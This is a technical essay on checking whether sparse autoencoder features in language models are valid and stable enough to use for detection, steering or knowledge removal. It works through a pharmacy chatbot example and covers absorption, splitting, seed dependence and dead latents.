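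Steering provides evidence of an effect, but a strong push may reveal little about what the model does without steering. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration fixed a latent at ten times its natural maximum. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features likens this to stimulating tissue far beyond its normal range, where the response may come from forcing the system into a state it never otherwise enters. Guo and colleagues found a related limit when they used gradients to predict the effects of steering. Their predictions usually had the right direction when they pushed a latent as far as its highest observed value, but at five times that distance, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases.

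Showing that a component matters is also not enough to show what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When researchers suddenly silenced a song region in the brains of zebra finches, the birds' singing suffered at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so its immediate effect was a poor guide to the region's own role. Ablating an attention head in a language model creates a similar complication, because later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

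This matters little to a pharmacy that only wants to steer its chatbot towards fewer doses. If the goal is to remove knowledge, relying on a direction that the model doesn't use would be a serious mistake, because deleting that direction leaves the knowledge in place.

### How existing frameworks grade such claims

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, complain that the field has no standard system for auditing its experiments. Mechanistic Validity is the closest thing to one for features. The project's introduction and case studies carry no author's name, and its taxonomy page gives 16 May 2026 as the last update. Its case study treats SAE features as a class and asks whether they are real computational units that a model uses. It rates them on 27 criteria, in five groups, and the overall rating in every group is "weak":

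| Type of validity | Criteria | Main reasons for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Falsifiability, structural plausibility, task specificity, minimality, convergent validity | Few papers state what would disprove a label, or check whether another method finds the same feature |
| Internal | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity, consistency, confound control | Ablation and steering work for some strong features; most of the dictionary is untested |
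| External | Intervention reach, graded response, selectivity, effect magnitude, robustness, generalisation across architectures | Researchers rarely measure off-target effects |
| Measurement | Reliability, invariance, baseline separation, sensitivity, calibration, construct coverage | Another training run can produce a different dictionary |
| Interpretive | Level declaration, match between level and evidence, narrative coherence, exclusion of alternatives, honesty about scope | Labels such as "deception" go further than the evidence |

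Only one of the 27 criteria, level declaration, gets a clear pass. It requires researchers to state what kind of claim they are making. The final verdict is "Proposed to Causally suggestive", which covers the bottom two of the five tiers in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*. A "proposed" claim is precise enough to test but has no causal evidence yet. To become "causally suggestive", it needs an experiment in which ablating the component changes the behaviour more than ablating random components of the same size. The higher tiers are "mechanistically supported", "triangulated" and "validated (within scope)". Most features are in the lowest tier, and a few strong ones approach the second.

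The ratings are judgements about the literature and come with few measurements, though Guo and colleagues have since supplied some of the missing ablation data. A bigger problem for reuse is that the project grades a different claim. It requires causal evidence for any rating above the lowest tier, so a latent that caught 99% of doses in new replies would still be only "proposed", even though the pharmacy's alarm doesn't need causal evidence. The ratings are more relevant to steering and removal, where the missing data on side effects would be a good reason not to use a feature yet.

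Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a rule from economics. A researcher who makes a causal claim should state the assumptions under which the evidence would imply it, which economists call identification assumptions. For SAEs, Lin and Liu list four:

- The dictionary recovers the model's own features rather than an arbitrary alternative.
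- The features don't break down into simpler ones.
- Each feature stands for one concept.
- The dictionary includes every feature that matters causally.

In May 2026 they reported an audit of ten papers, including work on SAEs by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation measure, such as how well each feature matches a single concept, as if it supported the causal claim by itself.

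Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers and found that 19 or 26 of them relied on a validation measure in this way, depending on how strictly they resolved disagreements. They again report no dedicated sections, but their coders saw only abstracts and basic details, where a section in the main text would not show up. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence on the missing sections, even though a single coder did it and the papers were not a random sample.

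Their remedy is useful regardless of the exact counts. Authors should say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and list its assumptions by number. For each assumption, they should give a test, a sensitivity check or a finding that would count against it, and explain what happens to the conclusion if the assumption fails. The pharmacy could do this for its effect link in half a page. One assumption might be that turning the latent down affects only answers about doses, and a drop in correct answers about opening times or prices would count against it.

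Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half allow a stronger reading than the evidence supports. They call these mismatches potential gaps because a verb like "encodes" can mean either that a model uses some information or only that someone can recover it.

Joshi and colleagues discuss the view of Neel Nanda and others that a causal account isn't necessary, and that researchers should instead choose good proxy tasks and judge a method by its results. They reply that success on a proxy carries over only if the evidence rules out explanations under which the method would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite SAE-based classifiers that failed when the data changed.

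I think good results are enough for a pharmacy that rechecks its alarm on fresh replies every month. They are less reassuring if the pharmacy uses the feature to remove knowledge from the model, because it would have to trust that no future prompt will bring that knowledge back.

### Where the comparison with tests breaks down

An engineer can set a latent to zero and see how the model's behavior changes, roughly as if an examiner could remove a student's knowledge of algebra and see what happened to the rest of their schoolwork. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) counts such interventions as an advantage that machine learning has over cognitive science. It also notes that a model can take much longer tests than a person and start each one fresh. Because they can intervene, people who reuse a feature have less excuse than an examiner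 for inferring an effect from correlations.

Features have another disadvantage compared with test questions. A test writer usually starts with a skill, decides which parts to cover and then writes the questions. An SAE produces its latents first and people name them afterwards, so there is no prior specification to check them against. A latent's value is exact because a formula computes it, but the formula was learned in training. Mechanistic Validity's case study describes the worry as "The instrument creates the object." Joshi and colleagues point out that many different dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well, so a low loss doesn't show which one is right.

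This is a serious problem for the claim that a model has its own dosage feature, but a less serious one for an alarm. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat Borsboom's causal definition and Kane's method as complementary, because the first defines validity and the second is a way to assess it. The pharmacy can use Kane's method to find out whether its alarm detects doses without first determining the model's true units.

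It is also unclear what counts as the examinee. In detection, the examinee is most naturally each passage of text, and the latent's value is its score. Error rates, cut-off scores and comparisons between populations then work much as they do in education. Steering has no examinee. The latent is more like a drug, and its users need to know the dose, the effect and the side effects, which is why Mechanistic Validity takes its criteria for interventions from pharmacology. Training on a feature is more like rating teachers by their students' scores, because the model changes in response to the measure.

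## Checking that the feature is a stable unit

The pharmacy's engineer found the dosage latent in one dictionary, trained at one size and from one random starting point. Another training run might have produced the same latent, several narrower ones, or nothing like it. The engineer can test this by varying the dictionary size and the random seed, which determines an SAE's initial weights. If the latent changes a lot across these runs, it depends more on the training run than its label suggests.

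### Feature splitting

A broad latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) repeats an early example from Bricken and colleagues, whose small dictionary had a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary instead had one latent that fired on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encoded plain text. A dosage latent could similarly split into separate latents for tablets, inhalers and injections.

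Splitting isn't always a fault. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both were easy to find, and some uses might need the distinction. The danger is finding one and assuming it covers the whole concept.

To detect a split, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They measure each classifier by its F1 score, which is high only if most of its flags are correct and it catches most of the cases. If adding one more latent raises the score by over 0.03, they count that as a split. The second latent clearly raised the score for "L" but barely changed it for "N".

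### How absorption lowers the loss

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent is still there and looks right, but it fails to fire on some cases where a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues illustrate this with the word "short", which always starts with S.

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction g and "short" as a direction s, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is g on "snake" and g + s on "short". In the dictionary people would hope for, one latent reads and writes g and another reads and writes s. Both fire at 1 on "short", and together they rebuild g + s exactly.

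The following dictionary rebuilds the same activations with only one active latent per word:

| Latent | Reads | Writes | Value on "snake" | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | g − s | g | 1 | 0 |
| Specific | s | s + g | 0 | 1 |

On "short", the −s in the general latent's encoder cancels the g, so that latent doesn't fire. The specific latent adds both directions to the reconstruction by itself. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the sparsity penalty is lower. The penalty is 2 when two latents fire at 1 with directions of length 1, and about 1.41 when one latent fires at 1 with a direction of length √2.

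Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the general latent reads g − δs and the specific latent writes s + δg, for any δ between 0 and 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. Their penalty does not depend on the length of the directions, so the penalty on "short" is 2 − δ, which falls steadily as absorption increases. In this setup, no other part of the loss increases with absorption.

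They also trained an SAE on artificial data with four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one could occur only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature of that pair but still recovered the two features outside it.

Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues let the general feature vary slightly in strength. Its latent then fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were fully present, and did not fire when the general feature fell to 0.75. The pharmacy's alarm, with its 0.5 threshold, would have missed both cases.

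Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" in a second sense, for the collapse of a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, into one shared "fruit" direction. For a penalty that counts active latents, they calculate that the shared direction gives a lower training loss than separate latents once the penalty's weight exceeds α²k/(k − 1), where k is how many members of the family are active at once and α measures how much each adds to the shared direction. On synthetic data, the formula was within 15% of the actual transition in all 30 settings. A strong sparsity penalty can therefore remove a dictionary's specific latents, as well as making its general ones miss some cases.

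### Absorption in real dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues chose spelling as their test because nobody disputes which words start with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompts that showed a few worked examples and then asked for the first letter of a word, and they recorded the activation at the word itself. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly, for each letter on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. They looked for the matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

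In one dictionary, latent 6510 looked like a clean "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

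Ablating latent 1085 damaged the model's answer on "short" far more than ablating any other latent. Chanin and colleagues then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test. Ablating what remained had no significant effect, so the model had been using the absorbed part to spell the word.

To measure how common absorption is, they looked at words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the latents for that letter activated. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest and its direction was slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger and sparser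 SAEs.

The measure probably understates the problem, because it misses words where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has moved the letter information to a later position in the prompt. First letters are also an unusually tidy hierarchy. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts and adds a graded score for cases where the main latents supply only part of the expected direction.

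### No single right dictionary size

If splitting and absorption get worse in larger dictionaries, there may be a size at which each latent matches one thing in the model. Leask and colleagues tested this idea. They call a set of units canonical if there is only one such set (unique), it leaves nothing out (complete), and its units don't break down into smaller ones (atomic).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an SAE is complete by adding latents from a larger SAE to it. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. The experiments used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

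Even an SAE with 1,536 latents captured many features that one with 768 missed. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 on text where that latent didn't fire to 3.29 where it did, about twice the larger SAE's rise.

Larger dictionaries have a different problem, because one latent can combine features that the model represents separately. A model might represent three colours and three shapes separately, which needs six latents. A large dictionary could instead have nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then activates one latent instead of two. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that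 included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E.

The meta-SAE accounted for about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdowns are far from complete. They still carry information, since GPT-4o-mini, given only the labels of the parts, picked the original latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on the model. Leask and colleagues conclude that no SAE size gives a canonical set of latents and that users should try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

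### Matching latents across random seeds

Changing only the seed is a stricter test, because there is no obvious reason for two runs of the same size to differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. Each run orders its latents arbitrarily, so latent 500 in one run does not correspond to latent 500 in the next, and the latents have to be paired before the runs can be compared.

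Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 from the first run has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, both from the second run, while A2 from the first run has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing the two closest latents first would match A1 with B1 and leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

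Paulo and Belrose did this matching once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The similarities formed two clusters. In the high cluster, partners usually fired in similar contexts and had similar labels. In the low cluster, the algorithm had mostly paired unrelated latents that were left over. The gap between the clusters makes the 0.7 threshold less arbitrary than it looks.

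Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Agreement was lower for larger SAEs and higher after longer training.

The latents without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but many had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a similarity of 0.10. A good label is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latent.

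In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a control model, a copy of GPT-2 with random weights that had learned nothing about language. The SAEs' latents could still get high detection scores for their labels, but few reappeared when the SAEs were trained with another seed, so comparing seeds revealed a problem that the scores did not.

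### How much consistency is possible

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have been too quick to accept this. They want consistency across runs to be a standard measure of an SAE's quality, partly because labels are expensive to produce and become useless if the next dictionary has different latents. Their measure, PW-MCC, is the average similarity of the decoder directions after Hungarian matching:

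PW-MCC = (1/n) × (|cos₁| + |cos₂| + … + |cosₙ|)

Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.80 between features from different runs on Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs, which fix how many latents may fire at once. On synthetic data with 16 known features, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, and runs agreed with one another about as well.

A dictionary in which every pair has a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.80, but so does one in which three quarters of the pairs match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.2, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the latents are shared. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose did and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results, so their figure is closer to what careful training can achieve than to what a downloaded dictionary is likely to have. *Stable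 and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids the confusion by reporting three figures: the average of each latent's best match, the share of best matches above 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter share.

The overall average also hides a difference in similarity between common and rare latents. In the Pythia-160M experiment, the rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. This is a problem for reuse because the things people most want to detect or remove are often rare in ordinary text.

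The studies disagree about which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK better than the older SAEs that use a sparsity penalty, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, side with Paulo and Belrose. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of other runs contain a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% do. These are their results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents:

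| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable design also gives the worst reconstruction. The disagreement may have arisen because the penalty-based SAEs in Song and colleagues' experiment had many latents that almost never fired, which pulled down their average. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

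### What newer designs have fixed

The clearest improvement is in absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several dictionaries, each nested inside the next. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every size.

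The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the general latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of g + s, and its squared error is 2. If the general latent fires, only s is missing and the error is 1. Absorption therefore increases the smallest dictionary's error, but only when the two latents are in different groups. A small dictionary that contains both can still use absorption without this extra error.

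On the first-letter test with Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with the same average number of active latents. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

Matryoshka training has not solved seed dependence. In Song and colleagues' comparison, which included a Matryoshka design, plain TopK and BatchTopK had the highest consistency. HierarchicalTopK, which did well in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, is a different method that trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

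More training doesn't remove the problem either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. It worked better to pool the latents from several runs, keep those that recurred most often, and briefly train a new dictionary starting from them. The new dictionary had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance.

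Gerasimov and colleagues also partly explain the unstable latents. Many different pairs of axes work equally well for locating points on a flat surface. Similarly, a group of unstable latents may cover the same small region of the activation space in every run but divide it up differently. They built an artificial example with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but a given latent for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the regions covered by unstable latents were similar from run to run. Removing unstable latents also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones.

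### Same direction, different behaviour

Most of these studies match latents by direction alone, which can mislead. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can write exactly the same direction but never fire together, or always fire together but write directions at right angles.

Comparing only decoders can make a latent look unchanged when it has split. Suppose a latent splits into three that write in the same direction as the original and each account for a third of its squared activity. Each new latent has a decoder similarity of 1 with the original, but its firing pattern has a similarity of only √(1/3), or about 0.58.

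For ablation, the most relevant comparison is between the effects of ablating matched latents. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) ablated latents in image models and, separately, their partners from another seed. A pair passed if the two effects differed by no more than half the size of the first latent's effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an SAE with random decoder directions. These rates may not carry over to language models.

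Li also tried to predict the result without running the rest of the model, by comparing what the two latents write into the activation. The difference, relative to the first latent's contribution, is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ the similarity of the firing patterns, and r the ratio of their overall firing strengths. Suppose two latents fire equally strongly (r = 1) and have nearly the same direction (c = 0.95), but their firing patterns only partly agree (ρ = 0.7). The error is then 2 − 1.33 = 0.67, well above the 0.25 that Li allows, even though the pair would easily pass a cut-off of 0.7 on direction. This prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting on the first set of test images, but Li added it after seeing the main results.

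### What instability does to each use

Absorption is most harmful to detection. If a separate latent for insulin has absorbed the dosage direction, the pharmacy's alarm won't go off for any reply about insulin doses. This failure could easily go unnoticed in an overall test. If 4% of the test replies concern insulin and the alarm catches everything else, it catches 96% of doses and meets the 95% target.

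Splitting and absorption both interfere with removing a concept. When a concept has split into three latents, ablating one leaves the other two in place. In absorbed cases, ablating the general latent does nothing because its value is already zero, while ablating the specific latent also removes the general direction. In the spelling example, removing the word "short" this way would also damage the model's representation of the word's first letter.

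Steering is less affected by absorption, since the decoder direction of an absorbed latent can still be the right one to add. In the derivation above, the general latent writes g whether or not absorption has occurred. The specific latent is riskier to steer with because after absorption it writes s + g, so steering towards "short" also pushes the model towards other words starting with S.

A training penalty on the dosage latent would miss the same cases as the alarm. When the latent is inactive, as it is on insulin, it adds nothing to the penalty, and small changes to the activation usually leave it inactive. The penalty therefore provides no training signal to change the model's behaviour on insulin, and the model would learn to avoid only the doses that the latent detects.

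Seed dependence mainly weakens claims about the model itself. If a dosage latent appears in one run out of ten, the engineer can't conclude that the model has a dosage feature of its own. Seed dependence also makes maintenance harder, because a new dictionary may have no latent that the old label and test results apply to.

### Whether a useful feature has to be stable

The pharmacy could reply that it doesn't need a canonical feature because it will keep using the same dictionary. If the latent detects doses in new replies, it doesn't matter what a different seed would have produced. Paulo and Belrose themselves describe SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends presenting them as one valid approximation among several.

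Song and colleagues accept a single run for exploration but want evidence of stability for stronger claims, such as those about causes or safety. They doubt that anyone can build reliable accounts of a model's larger mechanisms from units that change from run to run.

The pharmacy has the better argument when the feature is used as a fixed alarm. A second dictionary is still useful for removing the knowledge. If it finds dosage latents in directions the first one missed, the engineer learns where some of the knowledge might remain.

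Absorption is still a problem even if the reply is right, because a gap in a latent's coverage is a fault in the dictionary the pharmacy is using, whether or not other runs produce the same gap.

### Checks to run

The easiest checks need only the existing dictionary and a set of labelled examples. The engineer should sort the examples by kind, such as tablets, inhalers, eye drops and insulin, because a single overall score can hide a kind that the feature misses.

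| Check | How to run it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Measure how often the latent fires on each kind of example | It is silent or weak on a whole kind |
| Splitting | Train classifiers on the best latent, the best two and the best three | The F1 score rises by more than about 0.03 with an extra latent |
| Absorption | On missed examples, ablate the other active latents one at a time | One specific latent has a large effect, and its direction overlaps with the concept's |
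| Dictionary size | Look for close matches in a smaller and a larger dictionary | The latent merges with something unrelated, breaks up or disappears |
| Random seed | Train more SAEs and compare encoder directions, decoder directions and firing patterns | The best match is below 0.7, or the directions agree but the firing patterns don't |
| Effect across seeds | Ablate the latent and its match on the same text | The changes in output differ by more than half the size of the first |

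The absorption check needs a direction for the concept, which a linear probe can supply. It also needs a task where the model's answer depends on the concept, because otherwise the ablations won't affect the answer.

Two extra seeds give only limited evidence that a latent is stable, because a latent that appears in half of all runs still has a 25% chance of appearing in both. With five extra seeds, its chance of appearing in all of them falls to about 3%. Published collections may not help. According to Paulo and Belrose, DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement within that collection may be misleadingly high.

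A failed check often points to a repair. If doses have split across three latents, the engineer can treat the three as one feature and test them together. If the alarm misses insulin doses, adding the insulin latent may catch them, but it may also cause false alarms on replies that mention insulin without a dose. A latent that fails only the seed checks can stay in the alarm if the pharmacy keeps the dictionary fixed and does not claim that the model itself has a dosage feature.

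## Checking what the dictionary leaves out

The checks so far start from a latent the engineer has already found, so they can't reveal a concept for which the dictionary has no working latent. Suppose the pharmacy also wants an alarm for a medicine it rarely sells, and no label in the dictionary mentions that medicine. The model may not represent the medicine, the SAE may have failed to learn it, or a suitable latent may exist but never have fired on the text used for labelling.

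### How researchers count dead latents

A dead latent is one that never, or almost never, fires on a stated sample of text. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire for 10 million tokens, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted the same rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical search, instead counts a latent as dead if it fires on none of its training documents or training queries. Neuronpedia's page on one Gemma Scope SAE, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists a "Dead Latent Threshold" of 15, so a latent can apparently fire a few times and still count as dead.

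The count also depends on the size of the sample. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, derive a formula for one kind of dead latent at the start of training:

share dead = Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and γ compares the size of the average activation with how much activations vary from token to token. C grows with the number of samples, from about 4.26 for 100,000 to 5.20 for 10 million. If γ is 5, the smaller sample gives 20% dead latents and the larger one 15%. The latents are the same, but the larger sample includes more of the unusual inputs that make them fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test of SAEs on artificial data, likewise reports that its "dead" latents still fired occasionally.

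### How training produces them

Reconstruction training corrects a latent's encoder only on text where the latent fires, so a latent that never fires tends to stay that way. Simon and colleagues describe two ways a latent can end up never firing: its encoder total may be below zero on every input, or, in a TopK SAE, other latents may always have higher values.

A latent can fire on every input, or on none, before training begins. Suppose one number in the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent that multiplies the large number by 0.01 starts with a total near +10 and fires on every input, while one that multiplies it by −0.01 starts near −10 and never fires. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents (ones that never fire) on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. When they subtracted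 the average activation first, the share of latents that were dead at the start on AlphaFold3 fell from 98% to under 5%.

An older remedy is resampling. Researchers pause training at intervals, find the latents that have been silent, and give them new weights that point towards whatever the SAE currently reconstructs worst. Gao and colleagues did this four times in each run of their GPT-2 comparison SAEs. For their own design they used an auxiliary loss, which works continuously:

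1. Flag every latent that has been silent for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the flagged latents that respond most strongly to x, typically 512 of them, and use only these to rebuild the error. Call the result ê.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖²/32 to the loss.

Suppose the error is (0, 1) and a flagged latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) gets the value 0.5. It rebuilds (0.3, 0.4) and leaves (−0.3, 0.6), which has a squared size of 0.45 and adds about 0.014 to the loss. Training can lower that amount by turning the latent towards (0, 1), the part the active latents missed. The extra step adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. It does not directly help latents whose totals are below zero, because they contribute nothing to ê and so get no correction.

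### Dead latents in published dictionaries

Dead latents are much less common in recent language-model SAEs than they were in early 2024. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for seven Qwen models, used the auxiliary loss and reports a "negligible number" of dead latents in almost all of the SAEs.

| Source | Dictionary | Share dead |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, 1 million latents | 2% |
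| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, 4 million latents | 35% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million latents | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2, 2 million latents, no remedies | Up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, 16 million latents, with remedies | 7% |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen models, about 32,000 to 128,000 latents | "Negligible" in almost all |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini text embeddings, 9,216 latents, no auxiliary loss | 29.4% |
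| *Explanations that Transfer* | The same, with the auxiliary loss | 0.4% |

The rows use different counting rules, so small differences between them mean little. A distribution is more useful than a single share. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) plots the distribution of how often latents fire over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens.

### What a dead latent does and doesn't show

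An unused latent does no harm in itself, since it adds nothing to the reconstruction, but it wastes capacity. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million latents were alive.

How often a concept appears in the training data affects whether it gets a latent. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that matched chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text like the training data. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion living latents to be likely to include a medicine that appears once in a billion tokens.

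A dictionary with few dead latents can therefore still miss many concepts. If the same relation held for a dictionary with 32,000 latents, all alive, many concepts rarer than about one in 32,000 tokens would have no latent of their own. Even the dictionary with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, the pharmacy can't monitor or steer that concept with a single latent, but it may be able to combine several. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State, which together identify New York City.

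Dead latents pose a different risk when the text changes. A latent that never fired on web pages may fire on a customer's message full of prescription shorthand. Nobody will have labelled it, because labelling starts from passages that make a latent fire. Published figures for the share of dead latents are a poor guide to how often this happens, since researchers usually measure that share on text similar to the training data.

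### How much text silence requires

Suppose a concept occurs once in a million tokens, independently of where it occurred before. The chance that a sample of n tokens doesn't contain it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

If a concept occurs independently, on average once per million tokens, the chance that a sample doesn't contain it is 37% for a million tokens and 5% for 3 million. An engineer who wants to be 95% sure that the concept appears at least once therefore needs about 3 million tokens.

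More text is needed before a latent's failure to fire is strong evidence about the concept. A sample of 10 million tokens contains about ten occurrences of the concept. If a latent fires on a share r of occurrences, the chance that it never fires in the sample is e^(−10r), which is 5% when r is 0.3. A latent that never fires in 10 million tokens can therefore be said, with 95% confidence, only to fire on at most 30% of occurrences. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 million tokens.

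Real text requires larger samples because mentions cluster. If the concept comes in groups of twenty mentions per document, a new document containing it appears only once in 20 million tokens, and the sample needed to be likely to include it rises from 3 million tokens to 60 million. For a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 10 million has a 90% chance of containing no mention.

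Collecting examples of the concept directly takes much less text. No activations on 300 separate examples gives the same 1% limit as no activations on 300 million ordinary tokens, provided the examples resemble the text the pharmacy will see.

### The same problem in testing

Educational testers call this kind of gap construct underrepresentation, meaning that a test leaves out important parts of what it is supposed to measure. A maths test with no geometry can still measure arithmetic accurately, but its scores don't support claims about mathematics as a whole. Likewise, an alarm built from latents for common medicines supports claims only about those medicines, even if it is labelled "drug dosages".

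A dictionary comes with no syllabus to check it against, so its user has to write one.

### What the reconstruction error may contain

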